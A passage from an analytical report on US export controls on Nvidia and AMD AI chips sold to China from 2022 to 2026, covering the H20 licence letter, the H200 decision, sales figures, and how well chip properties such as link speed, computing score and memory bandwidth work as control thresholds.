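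The third tool was the "is informed" letter, which BIS had already used to stop sales of the A100 and H100 in 2022 and to end sales of the A800 and H800 earlier than scheduled in 2023. BIS does not publish these letters, so other companies learn the terms only if a recipient discloses them.

### The April 2025 letter

Nvidia told investors on 15 April 2025 that the US government had notified it six days earlier of a licence requirement for the H20. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Eighteen months after BIS dropped interconnect bandwidth from the list entry, the government was using it again, along with memory bandwidth and apparently without a computing threshold.

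The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The H20 can perform 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 4,550 of them, placed close enough together, would reach the 200-petaflop limit in the supercomputer rule. Chinese internet companies were buying far more than that in total.

Nvidia did not disclose the numerical limits, but Intel's customers learned a set of them. The Financial Times reported that Intel had told Chinese clients it would need a licence for any chip with one of the following:

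- total DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more
- input-output bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more
- a sum of the two of 1,700 GB/s or more.

The table applies these limits to Nvidia's chips. Its last row is a card that Nvidia prepared later in 2025.

| Chip | Memory (GB/s) | NVLink plus PCIe (GB/s) | Sum (GB/s) | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 4,000 | 1,028 | 5,028 | Yes |
| L20 | 864 | 64 | 928 | No |
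| RTX 4090D | 1,008 | 64 | 1,072 | No |
| RTX Pro 6000D | 1,398 | 128 | 1,526 | No |

The H20 exceeds the memory bandwidth limit, but its links, at 1,028 GB/s, are slightly below the reported limit of 1,100 GB/s. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement that matching the H20's interconnect bandwidth was enough to require a licence. BIS may have given the two companies different numbers, or it may have counted the H20's links differently.

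The 2022 rule covered only chips that met both of its thresholds. Under the limits reported in 2025, a chip was covered if it met any one of them, and the limit on the sum of memory and interconnect bandwidth restricted trading one for the other. To keep its full interconnect bandwidth under that limit, an H20 would have had to give up 83 percent of its memory bandwidth. On their own, the reported limits would also cover the chips inside network switches, so the letters probably applied only to processors.

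The letter was expensive because it took effect without a transition period. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the requirement began, and it could not ship another $2.5 billion. It first expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and purchase commitments, but the final charge was $4.5 billion, according to Game Industry Library's (2025) summary of Nvidia's accounts. The final charge was about 11 times the quarterly loss in sales that Nvidia had warned of in 2022. AMD expected a charge of up to $800 million for its own China chip, the MI308.

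Nvidia then designed to the new limits. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the RTX Pro 6000D, a card for the Chinese market, had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, 2 GB/s below the limit. It had no NVLink and used ordinary graphics memory instead of the faster stacked kind.

### The reversal of summer 2025

On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had promised it licences for the H20, though the licence requirement stayed in place. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC the next day that Nvidia was offering China only its fourth-best chip, and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

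In August the administration said that Nvidia and AMD would have to hand over 15 percent of the proceeds. By the end of that month it had not published a regulation requiring this, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to China in the quarter that ended in July, and estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the next quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. It sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China that was not subject to the restrictions, according to AlphaStreet's transcript of the August earnings call.

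The Chinese orders did not come. On 31 July, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, including hidden ways to control it remotely. Nvidia denied the allegations. The Financial Times reported that officials in Beijing had also taken offence at Lutnick's remarks. It also reported that in September China's internet regulator told the country's largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D. By late October, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20 sales under licence, according to Game Industry Library. Its total revenue for the quarter ending that month was $57 billion, according to NVIDIA's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

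The RTX Pro 6000D met the US limits but failed because, by then, a chip for China also needed the Chinese government's approval. Such a chip had to be attractive enough to compete with Huawei's while staying within the US performance limits.

### The H200 decision

According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Donald Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 and AMD the MI325X in China, in return for a 25 percent share for the US government. Neither chip is a version made for China. The H200 computes as fast as the H100, with 43 percent more memory bandwidth and full NVLink. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 6.7 times that of the H20, whose sales to China the same administration had stopped eight months earlier.

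BIS implemented the decision on 15 January 2026 by moving such chips to case-by-case review, but the H200 stayed on the control list. The table applies the two ceilings in the Federal Register text, a TPP of 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
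| B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

BIS evidently set the computing ceiling to fit the MI325X, which is less than 1 percent below it. It had fitted the 2022 thresholds to the A100 in much the same way, but this time it wanted to allow the chip. Nvidia had been asking for more, and said on the August 2025 call that it was pressing the government to approve Blackwell, the chip generation that includes the B200.

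Designing a new chip just below these ceilings would bring little benefit. BIS describes the policy as limited to products already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. Exports are also capped at half of a product's American sales, so the cap for a chip made only for China would be zero. Applicants must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch.

The remaining conditions control how many chips China can buy and who can use them. Exporters must show that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers. Chinese buyers must not be part of the military. The testing laboratory may check a sample from each shipment instead of every chip. BIS extended the case-by-case policy to the supercomputer control too, so it no longer presumes that it will deny a license for a large cluster of H200s under that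 control.

Only exports from the United States qualify. Applications to ship the same chips from another country still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Chips made in Taiwan must therefore enter the United States before they go to China, and the US government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The route may also have a legal purpose, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

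Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the policy in a BIS press release. He said that controls should "evolve with changes in technology" and that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. BIS expected to receive about 100 more licence applications a year because of the change.

### What Nvidia actually sold

The H200 sold better in China than the H20 had under licence, but never in large numbers by Nvidia's standards.

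| Quarter ending | Chip | Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20, before the letter | $4.6 billion |
| July 2025 | H20 | None |
| October 2025 | H20, under licence | About $50 million |
| July 2026 | H200, under licence | Less than 1 percent of data-centre revenue |
| October 2026 | H200 and related chips, under licence | $2.4 billion |
| January 2027 (forecast) | Any data-centre processor | None |

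Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that by July 2026 the US government had licensed more Chinese buyers, but deliveries remained negligible. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $89 billion in the quarter that ended that month. The H200's share was therefore less than $0.9 billion.

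The main obstacle was Beijing, which decided on H200 imports case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, nearly 50 times as many as DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, but most had to stay outside the mainland. In practice they had to go to Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

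*NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nvidia told investors Chinese restrictions kept it from selling all the H200s its licences covered, and that it took a $0.4 billion charge. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware.

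Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the following quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was about 2 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, whereas China and the other affected markets had supplied 20 to 25 percent while the A800 and H800 were on sale. When Nvidia reported the quarter's figures on 17 November 2026, it said it had stopped shipping the chips. It forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre processors to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

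At the start of December 2026, the January policy still allowed licences for the H200. The changes that Morrison Foerster lists in the November rule on remote access do not affect that policy. China still restricted imports, and its Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over the new American rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Nvidia had withdrawn from the trade, which both governments only partly allowed.

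Congress may tighten US export controls. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, said several members wanted export-control bills included in the annual defence act. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of successfully lobbying against similar provisions the year before, according to *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, an edited transcript by Decoding Fox News (2026).

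### Compliance or evasion?

Nvidia's first defence of its China variants is that it followed the law. Huang (2026) wrote in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, for the same hearing, that the government "sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully". BIS had published numerical thresholds, and Nvidia sold chips that complied with them. When officials disliked the result, they changed the requirement through a new rule in 2023 and a letter in 2025.

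Critics answer that a company can follow a rule's text and still defeat its purpose, which was the point of Raimondo's warning. Warren made the broader charge at the hearing that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China, some to Chinese military companies, and had put profits ahead of national security.

Much of the hearing concerned the smuggling of restricted chips. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott's complaints about smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access. Huang said he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. But smuggling is illegal, whereas a chip like the H20 needed no licence until April 2025, so evidence of smuggling is of little use in assessing the legal sale of such chips.

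The variants defeated the rules to different degrees. The H800 comes closest to the critics' description, because BIS wanted to limit training and the H800 trained models nearly as well as the H100. The H20 did not undo the 2023 rule in the same way, because it took almost five times as long as an H800 to train a large dense model and excelled at a task BIS had not tried to control. Using more H20s can partly make up for their slower training. A million of them have the same peak computing speed as about 150,000 H100s, although linking so many slow chips would be wasteful.

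The government's own conduct makes it harder to argue that Nvidia evaded the rules with the H20. Raimondo's Commerce Department knew the chip's specifications and left it on sale for more than a year. The Trump administration banned the H20, then approved its sale, and later approved the far more powerful H200. Critics can reasonably say the government was wrong to allow these sales.

Huang's second argument is that sales to China serve American interests. In remarks prepared for a congressional interview on 1 December 2026, he said that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market in which to build scale and develop its technical standards. He compared this to the loss of American leadership in 5G mobile networks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes the opposite view and wrote in July 2026 that the United States "should not sell powerful chips or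 chipmaking equipment to China". Both have money at stake, since Nvidia would gain the sales and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who would use the chips.

Chinese buyers mostly did not return when the US government let Nvidia sell again, because Beijing held them back. This counts against Huang's argument, but he can reply that the damage was already done, since China had learned from the H20 ban that the supply could stop suddenly. The timing gives this some support, because Chinese companies bought billions of dollars' worth of H20s up to April 2025, and Beijing's open campaign against Nvidia's chips began that summer.

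China's drive to make its own chips began before the H20 ban. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, argues that American controls push Chinese companies towards local suppliers and so strengthen the rival that Washington fears. He also mentions the $47 billion chip industry fund that China launched in May 2024. Nvidia was then selling the H20 without a licence, so lawful sales had not persuaded Beijing to rely on American chips. The earlier US controls may have been one reason for the fund, but no one can know what China would have spent without them.

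Developers' preferences also differ from their government's. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell systems, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export controls lawyer, said that some of this training might have happened in data centres outside China. If so, Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia's hardware when Nvidia was selling almost nothing to China, and they could use better chips than any variant Nvidia designed for them.

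## What makes a hardware property a reliable basis for control?

A hardware property is a reliable basis for control if a designer cannot reduce it without also reducing the capability the government wants to withhold. Interconnect bandwidth failed this test in 2022, because Nvidia could halve the H100's interconnect bandwidth and keep most of its training speed. No other property of a single chip meets every reasonable requirement either. Computing speed comes closest for training models, and memory bandwidth for running them.

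### Seven requirements

The history of entry 3A090 suggests seven requirements that officials can check before they set a threshold:

1. The property tracks the capability of concern. Halving it should cut training speed, or whatever else the government wants to limit, by close to half.
2. Buyers cannot cheaply replace it with more chips.
3. A designer cannot lower it on its own. Some properties accompany high performance in ordinary products without causing it, and a designer can separate the two.
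4. Exporters and officials can calculate it from public data.
5. Buyers cannot restore it after the sale.
6. It separates data-centre chips from consumer products.
7. It stays valid as chips and models change.

A ratio measures how well a property meets the first requirement. If a training step takes time C for computing and time L for NVLink traffic, with no overlap, then making the links 1 percent slower lengthens the step by about L/(C + L) percent. For the dense 72-billion-parameter model used earlier, running on H100s, that ratio is 0.17, and the corresponding ratio for computing speed, C/(C + L), is 0.83. A property that fully determined training speed would have a ratio of 1. If software overlaps all the NVLink traffic with computing, the ratio for link speed is 0 until the links become the bottleneck.

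### What a designer gives up

A chipmaker facing a threshold wants to keep the most useful performance that the rule allows. Under an "and" test, which covers only chips that meet both conditions, the designer has to escape just one of them. The loss is therefore

min(loss from lowering A, loss from lowering B).

Under an "or" test, the designer has to lower both properties, and the loss is at least as large as it would be from lowering either one alone.

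The table applies the 2022 thresholds (a computing score of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s) to the H100. The training times are for the same 72-billion-parameter model without overlap.

| Version of the H100 | Computing score | Links (GB/s) | Microseconds per token | Training speed kept | Escapes "and" test? | Escapes "or" test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15,800 | 1,028 | 120 | 100% | No | No |
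| Slower links (the H800) | 15,800 | 528 | 146 | 82% | Yes | No |
| Slower computing | Just under 4,800 | 1,028 | 349 | 34% | Yes | No |
| Both slower | Just under 4,800 | 528 | 374 | 32% | Yes | Yes |

If a rule restricts only chips that exceed limits on both processing speed and link bandwidth, a designer can avoid it by slowing the links and still keep 82 percent of the training speed. If exceeding either limit is enough to restrict a chip, the designer has to reduce both, and the exempt version keeps 32 percent. But the second rule also covers products that pose little risk, such as the RTX 4090 gaming card and network switch chips.

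BIS could have kept the "and" test and chosen a different number. For this model, slowing the links reduces performance as much as slowing the computing only if the link threshold is about 200 GB/s. That threshold would still have exempted gaming cards, whose PCIe connections carry 64 or 128 GB/s. However, the calculation assumes that engineers keep splitting every layer across eight chips. DeepSeek avoided that method when it trained on H800s, and a buyer who did the same would have lost less performance to slower links.

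The best way around a rule also depends on what customers want to do with the chip. The next table adds text generation, using the earlier example of a dense 70-billion-parameter model on a single chip serving very few users.

| Design | Rules it escapes | Training speed kept | Text-generation speed kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 2022 | 82% | 100% |
| H20 | 2023 | 17% | 119% |
| Hypothetical H20 with memory at 1,399 GB/s and links at 300 GB/s | 2023, and the limits reported in April 2025 | 16% | 42% |

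The 2023 rule severely limited training but did not limit this kind of text generation. A limit on memory bandwidth closes most of that gap, although a buyer could still split the model across several of the hypothetical chips to read it from memory faster.

Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, searched systematically for designs that the US rules still permit. In their models, optimised designs processed prompts 4 percent faster and generated text 27 percent faster than a restricted baseline chip. The larger gain in text generation is consistent with rules that limit computing power but leave memory mostly unrestricted.

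### Six properties compared

The two tables judge each property against the seven requirements.

| Requirement | Interconnect bandwidth | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the capability | Partly. Small effect on dense training, larger effect on fast answers from expert models | Yes for training, but hardly for text generation with few users | Indirectly. It reflects how advanced the design and manufacturing are |
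| More chips cannot replace it | No. About a fifth more H800s make up the loss | Partly. Extra chips need more power, space and links | Partly. It stops a designer from selling one chip as two or three |
| Costly for a designer to lower | No. The H800 kept 82 percent of training speed | Yes for training. The H20 kept 17 percent | No. Idle silicon lowers it |
| Public data | Mostly. Datasheets list it, but Biren's case showed that companies can count it differently | Yes. Datasheets list peak speeds | Partly. Some makers do not publish die areas |
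| Permanent | Probably, if the maker uses fuses, but hard to prove | Probably, for the same reason | Only if the idle units stay off |
| Separates consumer products | Yes. Current gaming cards have only PCIe | No. The RTX 4090 outscores the A100 | No. The RTX 4080 is denser than the A100 |
| Lasts | Partly. Its importance varies with the design of models and systems | Partly. Chips soon outgrow a fixed limit | Partly. Better factories raise the density of every new chip |

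| Requirement | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity | Aggregate compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the capability | Yes for text generation, much less for training | Partly. It determines how many chips a model needs | Yes for training, but it ignores memory and links |
| More chips cannot replace it | Partly. Linked chips can each read part of a model | No. Engineers can spread a model over more chips | Yes. The limit counts every covered chip |
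| Costly for a designer to lower | Yes for text generation | Partly. Sharing a model among more chips adds traffic | Yes, unless the new chip leaves the control list |
| Public data | Yes. Datasheets list it | Yes. Datasheets list it | No. Officials need sales records and must know the users |
| Permanent | Mostly, but a maker who only slows the memory must lock the setting | Mostly for stacked memory. A workshop can replace ordinary graphics memory | No. Buyers can move and combine chips |
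| Separates consumer products | Less than before. The RTX 5090 gaming card has 1,792 GB/s | Less than before. Some workstation cards have 96 gigabytes | Yes. Consumers do not buy hundreds of chips |
| Lasts | Partly. New models can need less memory traffic | Partly. Model sizes and number formats change | Mostly, but better methods get more from the same total |

Interconnect bandwidth is better for identifying what a chip is for than for limiting what it can do. Games run on a single card, so a fast link is good evidence that the maker designed the chip for clusters. When BIS dropped the link test, it had to rely instead on whether a chip was "designed or marketed" for data centres. Ning and Wentzlaff argue that features of a chip's architecture could replace the marketing criterion. They also suggest that a rule could describe gaming chips whose design inherently limits their AI performance.

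Chips with the same theoretical computing speed can differ widely in how fast they run a language model. Ning and Wentzlaff made performance easier to predict by adding architectural limits to the existing measures, which narrowed the range of results by a factor of up to 42.4 compared with computing speed alone. Their study deals with running models, so the best combination of limits for training could be different. A more detailed rule is also harder for exporters to apply, and if it covers only chips that meet every threshold, each added parameter gives designers another way to avoid it.

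Performance density is a sign of a chip's capability, not a cause of it. CSET describes it as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, which works well for chips built for ordinary customers but not for those padded with idle silicon. It is also harder to check than computing speed. CSET examined more than 100 chips and could not find the die area of some of them.

The memory bandwidth measure that BIS has used since January 2026, total DRAM bandwidth, leaves out memory built into the processor. The first chip from the American company Groq keeps a model's parameters in this built-in memory and has no DRAM, so its total DRAM bandwidth is zero. Its TPP is high enough for 3A090 to cover it anyway, but a slower chip of the same kind might not be covered. Because built-in memory is small, one model needs hundreds of these chips linked together, so a limit on link speed would catch some designs that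 a limit on DRAM bandwidth misses.

Software can also change which property matters. In *Ban the H20*, Somala estimates that GPU computing speed has tripled about every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6. Over four years, computing speed grows ninefold and memory bandwidth about 2.6-fold, so a fixed limit on computing speed falls behind the best chips much faster than a fixed limit on memory bandwidth. Memory becomes the tighter bottleneck as this gap widens. But Somala also describes how DeepSeek compressed its models' record of earlier text, which cut the memory needed for it by more than 90 percent. For short and medium-length texts, this shifted the bottleneck back towards computing without any change to the chips.

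### Will link speed matter more?

Nvidia and Huawei now sell systems that use fast links to connect far more than eight chips. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 chips in one rack, each with 1,800 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across several racks, mostly through optical cables, and gives each about 780 GB/s. An Ascend 910C has roughly 30 percent of the computing speed of a chip in the Nvidia rack, but Huawei's system has about 1.6 times the total computing speed of Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's system uses almost four times as much power as Nvidia's.

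The best argument for considering link speed again is that fast links make it easier to replace powerful chips with many weaker ones, which weakens any control on the computing speed of a single chip.

Expert-based models strengthen the argument. Zhao and colleagues' calculation for DeepSeek-V3, in which communication is the only bottleneck, can be extended to other link speeds:

| Link speed per chip, one way (GB/s) | Comparable link | Ceiling for each user (tokens per second) |
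|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400-gigabit network card | 67 |
| 200 | H800 NVLink | about 270 |
| 450 | H100 NVLink | about 610 |
| 900 | NVL72 | about 1,200 |

Halving link speed here halves the ceiling, so the ratio is 1, compared with 0.17 for dense training. The middle rows assume that fast links connect all the chips holding experts, but in H800 and H100 servers they connect only eight. Real chips also spend time computing and reading memory, so they would fall short of the higher ceilings and lose proportionally less from a cap on link speed.

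Measurements so far show a smaller effect. In June 2025, the developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, tested DeepSeek's model on a GB200 NVL72. Each chip generated 7,583 tokens per second, 2.7 times as many as an H100 in their previous test. Each GB200 chip has about 2.5 times the H100's computing speed and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth, which could account for most of the gain. For training, the 2026 *Megatron Core* benchmark reached 1,048 trillion operations per second per GB200 chip on DeepSeek-V3, about 2.7 times the 385 trillion that DeepSeek averaged on H800s. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the links, which also had to become faster to keep up with the rest of the chip.

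Link speed probably matters more for response time than for total output. Huawei reported in June 2025 that each chip in CloudMatrix384 generated 1,943 tokens per second when users could wait up to 50 milliseconds for each token, but only 538 when the limit was 15 milliseconds. Under the tighter limit, the system can serve fewer people at once, and communication delays take up more of the available time. Link speed is therefore a secondary property if the government is concerned about bulk text generation, but it matters more if the concern is fast reasoning by very large models.

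Entry 3A090 has no measure for systems of many chips joined by fast links. On CSET's reading, exporters add up the scores of chips on the same circuit board, but not across boards. Seventy-two chips with the H20's TPP of 2,368, each on a separate board, would have a combined TPP of about 170,000, about the same as 11 H100s, and no board would need a licence. BIS could limit the total computing power of all chips that share a fast link, but it would then have to define "fast", and designers would build groups of chips just below the limit.

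### Proposals for better thresholds

Analysts who want to keep hardware thresholds disagree about which properties to use. Bill Drexel of CNAS described the 2022 pairing of processing performance and interconnect bandwidth as a search for a sweet spot. The pairing exempted gaming cards, but the designer's calculation shows why it also allowed exports of the H800.

In CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Barath Harithas and Andreas Schumacher argue that BIS overrated link speed and underestimated what a buyer could do with many weaker chips. They write that manufacturers could understate a chip's link speed or make it configurable after sale. But the 2022 rule already covered chips that a buyer could program to exceed the limit, and DeepSeek's measurements confirm that Nvidia did slow the H800's links. Slowing them worked as a way around the rule because customers lost so little performance.

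Harithas and Schumacher make a stronger case for controlling high-bandwidth memory, which they suggest could be more effective than controlling GPUs alone because three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, made all of it in 2023. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* explains that factories make this memory separately and join it to the processor later, so a government can restrict it as a separate product. But the article also reports that Chinese companies kept acquiring it through loopholes in the year after the December 2024 controls.

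*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) also notes that paragraph 3A090.c, the control on separate memory, does not cover chips packaged together with their memory. The H200, for example, contains a type of memory that the United States bans from export to China when it is shipped separately, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The memory control therefore mainly restrains Chinese chipmakers, while buyers of American chips face the limits on processors.

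Somala wanted the government to restrict the H20 because running models had become central to AI progress, and older chips stay useful for that work much longer than for training. Somala estimates that a chip one generation old might run models at 60 to 70 percent of a current chip's speed. The article goes too far in counting a roughly 30-fold gain in efficiency as a Chinese advantage that offsets a 15-fold shortage of chips. It bases that gain on DeepSeek's R1 costing about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1. But that ratio matches the two companies' list prices, which include profit, and American developers could adopt the methods that DeepSeek published.

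Two Senate bills would put a broad "or" test into law. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* and the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) both cover a data-centre chip if it meets any one of these conditions:

- the existing combinations of TPP and performance density
- total DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more
- interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more
- a sum of the two bandwidths of 1,700 GB/s or more.

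TrendForce (2025) reported that Intel gave its Chinese clients the same bandwidth figures in April 2025. They would bring back a link-speed threshold, this time as one of several alternative conditions. The H20 does not meet the computing conditions, but both bills would cover it because it has 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

The broader test covers more harmless products, as the model predicts. Intel's Xeon 6980P, an ordinary server processor, has about 845 GB/s of memory bandwidth with its fastest memory, and 768 GB/s of PCIe bandwidth. Its links to other processors bring the total above 1,700 GB/s. The *AI OVERWATCH Act* exempts such central processors, but the earlier bill did not. Neither bill names network switch chips, so lawyers would have to decide whether these contain the required "digital processing unit".

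A designer could still make a chip that stays below the bills' numerical limits. Nvidia's L20 has a TPP of 1,912, a density of 3.1 and memory bandwidth of 864 GB/s. The density threshold at that TPP is 3.2, and the chip is also below all three bandwidth limits, so it meets none of the numerical conditions. The bills also cover products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to listed ones. Officials could use this clause to control a chip like the L20, but it means exporters can no longer tell from a datasheet whether they need a licence.

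The 2026 bill deals more directly with new variants. It would require Commerce to refuse every licence for China for chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 that exceed roughly the October 2023 computing thresholds. An older chip such as the H200 could still qualify for a licence, but Nvidia would gain nothing by designing a new chip with performance between those thresholds and the H200's.

Writing numbers into law makes them slow to change. Under the bill, Commerce could not revise the definition until 24 months after sending Congress a national AI strategy, while Nvidia needed about ten weeks to bring out the A800. BIS could still widen the bill's coverage in the meantime by tightening entry 3A090, since the bill covers everything in that entry.

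Nvidia opposes the *GAIN AI Act*, according to Technology Magazine's *Why is Nvidia Opposing the GAIN AI Act?* The company told Reuters in September 2025 that the bill would restrict competition in any industry that uses mainstream computing chips. The exemption for chips not meant for data centres partly addresses this objection, but many ordinary businesses also buy data-centre chips. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add three export-control measures, including the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, to the annual defence bill. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott first signalled support for such measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

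Other proposals would let thresholds change over time. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* notes that fixed limits quickly become outdated and describes a sliding scale as one alternative. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* discusses a version in which the United States sells chips about 18 months behind the best. At Somala's rate of growth, computing speed rises 2.3-fold in that time. Dividing the B200's TPP of about 36,000 by 2.3 gives roughly 15,800, the same as the H200's score.

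A moving threshold makes sense if the danger is that China will catch up with the United States. It works less well if the danger is a particular ability, such as designing a weapon, because the threshold will eventually exceed the computing power needed for it. The Council on Foreign Relations raises a more immediate objection: the H200 is far better for training than any other chip then available in China. A chip that is old by American standards can therefore still give a Chinese buyer a large advantage.

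Whether one chip is behind another also depends on the measure. The H200 has 20 percent more memory bandwidth than the B30A, a newer chip that Nvidia had proposed for China, according to the Council. A rule based on memory bandwidth alone would therefore rank the older H200 as more advanced.

### Quantity, use and location

Some critics would rely much less on specifications. Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, call restricting chips by performance thresholds "deeply flawed". Their evidence includes a large language model that Tencent trained on H20s, chips that met the US limits. They want the US government to follow Chinese models, code and papers closely to learn what developers can do and how efficiently they use permitted chips.

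Monitoring would help officials choose better thresholds, but it would not limit anyone's computing power. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, whereas Nvidia's figures for 16-bit arithmetic put it at 15 percent. Tencent was able to train a model on H20s, but the 2023 thresholds may still have hindered the company.

No single-chip threshold can stop a buyer from ordering more chips, but limits on quantity address this problem. In early 2026 BIS considered making licensing depend on how much computing power a company wanted to acquire. It withdrew the plan before issuing a rule, according to a Fudan University analysis that cites press reports of 5 March.

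A quantity limit can still allow large sales if it is set high. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that some researchers estimate the January 2026 policy, with its cap of half of American sales, would still allow Chinese buyers just under a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. The H200s would also provide about 20 times the computing power that the abandoned 2025 framework would have allowed a typical middle-tier country over three years.

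Quantity limits also need a unit, and so far BIS has used TPP. An H20 has 15 percent of an H100's TPP but generates text faster when it serves few users. A data centre built for that work could stay within a TPP limit and still provide much of what the government wants to restrict.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, emphasises enforcing the controls on use. Its paper *The H20 Problem* warned that more than 1.3 million H20s awaiting export were likely to end up in Chinese supercomputers, in violation of existing rules. Those chips would have had about the same combined TPP as 195,000 H100s, so the concern about scale was reasonable. The think tank also considers DeepSeek's V3 cluster a likely violation, but whether it is one depends on how officials count 32-bit arithmetic, so a use-based rule still needs clear technical definitions.

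Control also requires someone to observe how the chips are used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that US controls assume officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect shipments through third countries, and stop buyers from combining weaker chips. The controls do not provide these abilities, so the paper considers whether the hardware could.

One such mechanism is offline licensing, an idea that Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND helped to develop. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes how it could work:

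1. The chip starts up and confirms that its firmware is genuine.
2. It looks in its own memory for an unused licence, a small file that names the chip and allows a set number of clock cycles.
3. It adds those cycles to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs.
4. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops until it finds another valid licence.

A chip's specifications could matter less if the chip needed a renewable licence to run. The government could allow the export of a fast chip, then stop renewing its licence if the owner broke the conditions. The chip would not need an internet connection, because the owner could load the licence file by hand.

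The scheme works only if the buyer can't alter the firmware or reset the meter. Nvidia faced the same problem of making a limit permanent with the A800's links, but failure would matter more here because a buyer who defeats the meter gains an unrestricted chip. Nvidia also objects to this kind of control on security grounds. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. Supporters can reply that a licence stored on the chip doesn't let anyone connect to it remotely. Buyers might still refuse a chip that openly contained a cut-off, since Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia only days before Reber's statement over alleged remote controls in the H20.

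Metering also measures only how much a chip runs. Recommending videos uses up the licence as fast as training a military model does, so officials would still have to find out from the buyer or an inspection what the chip was computing.
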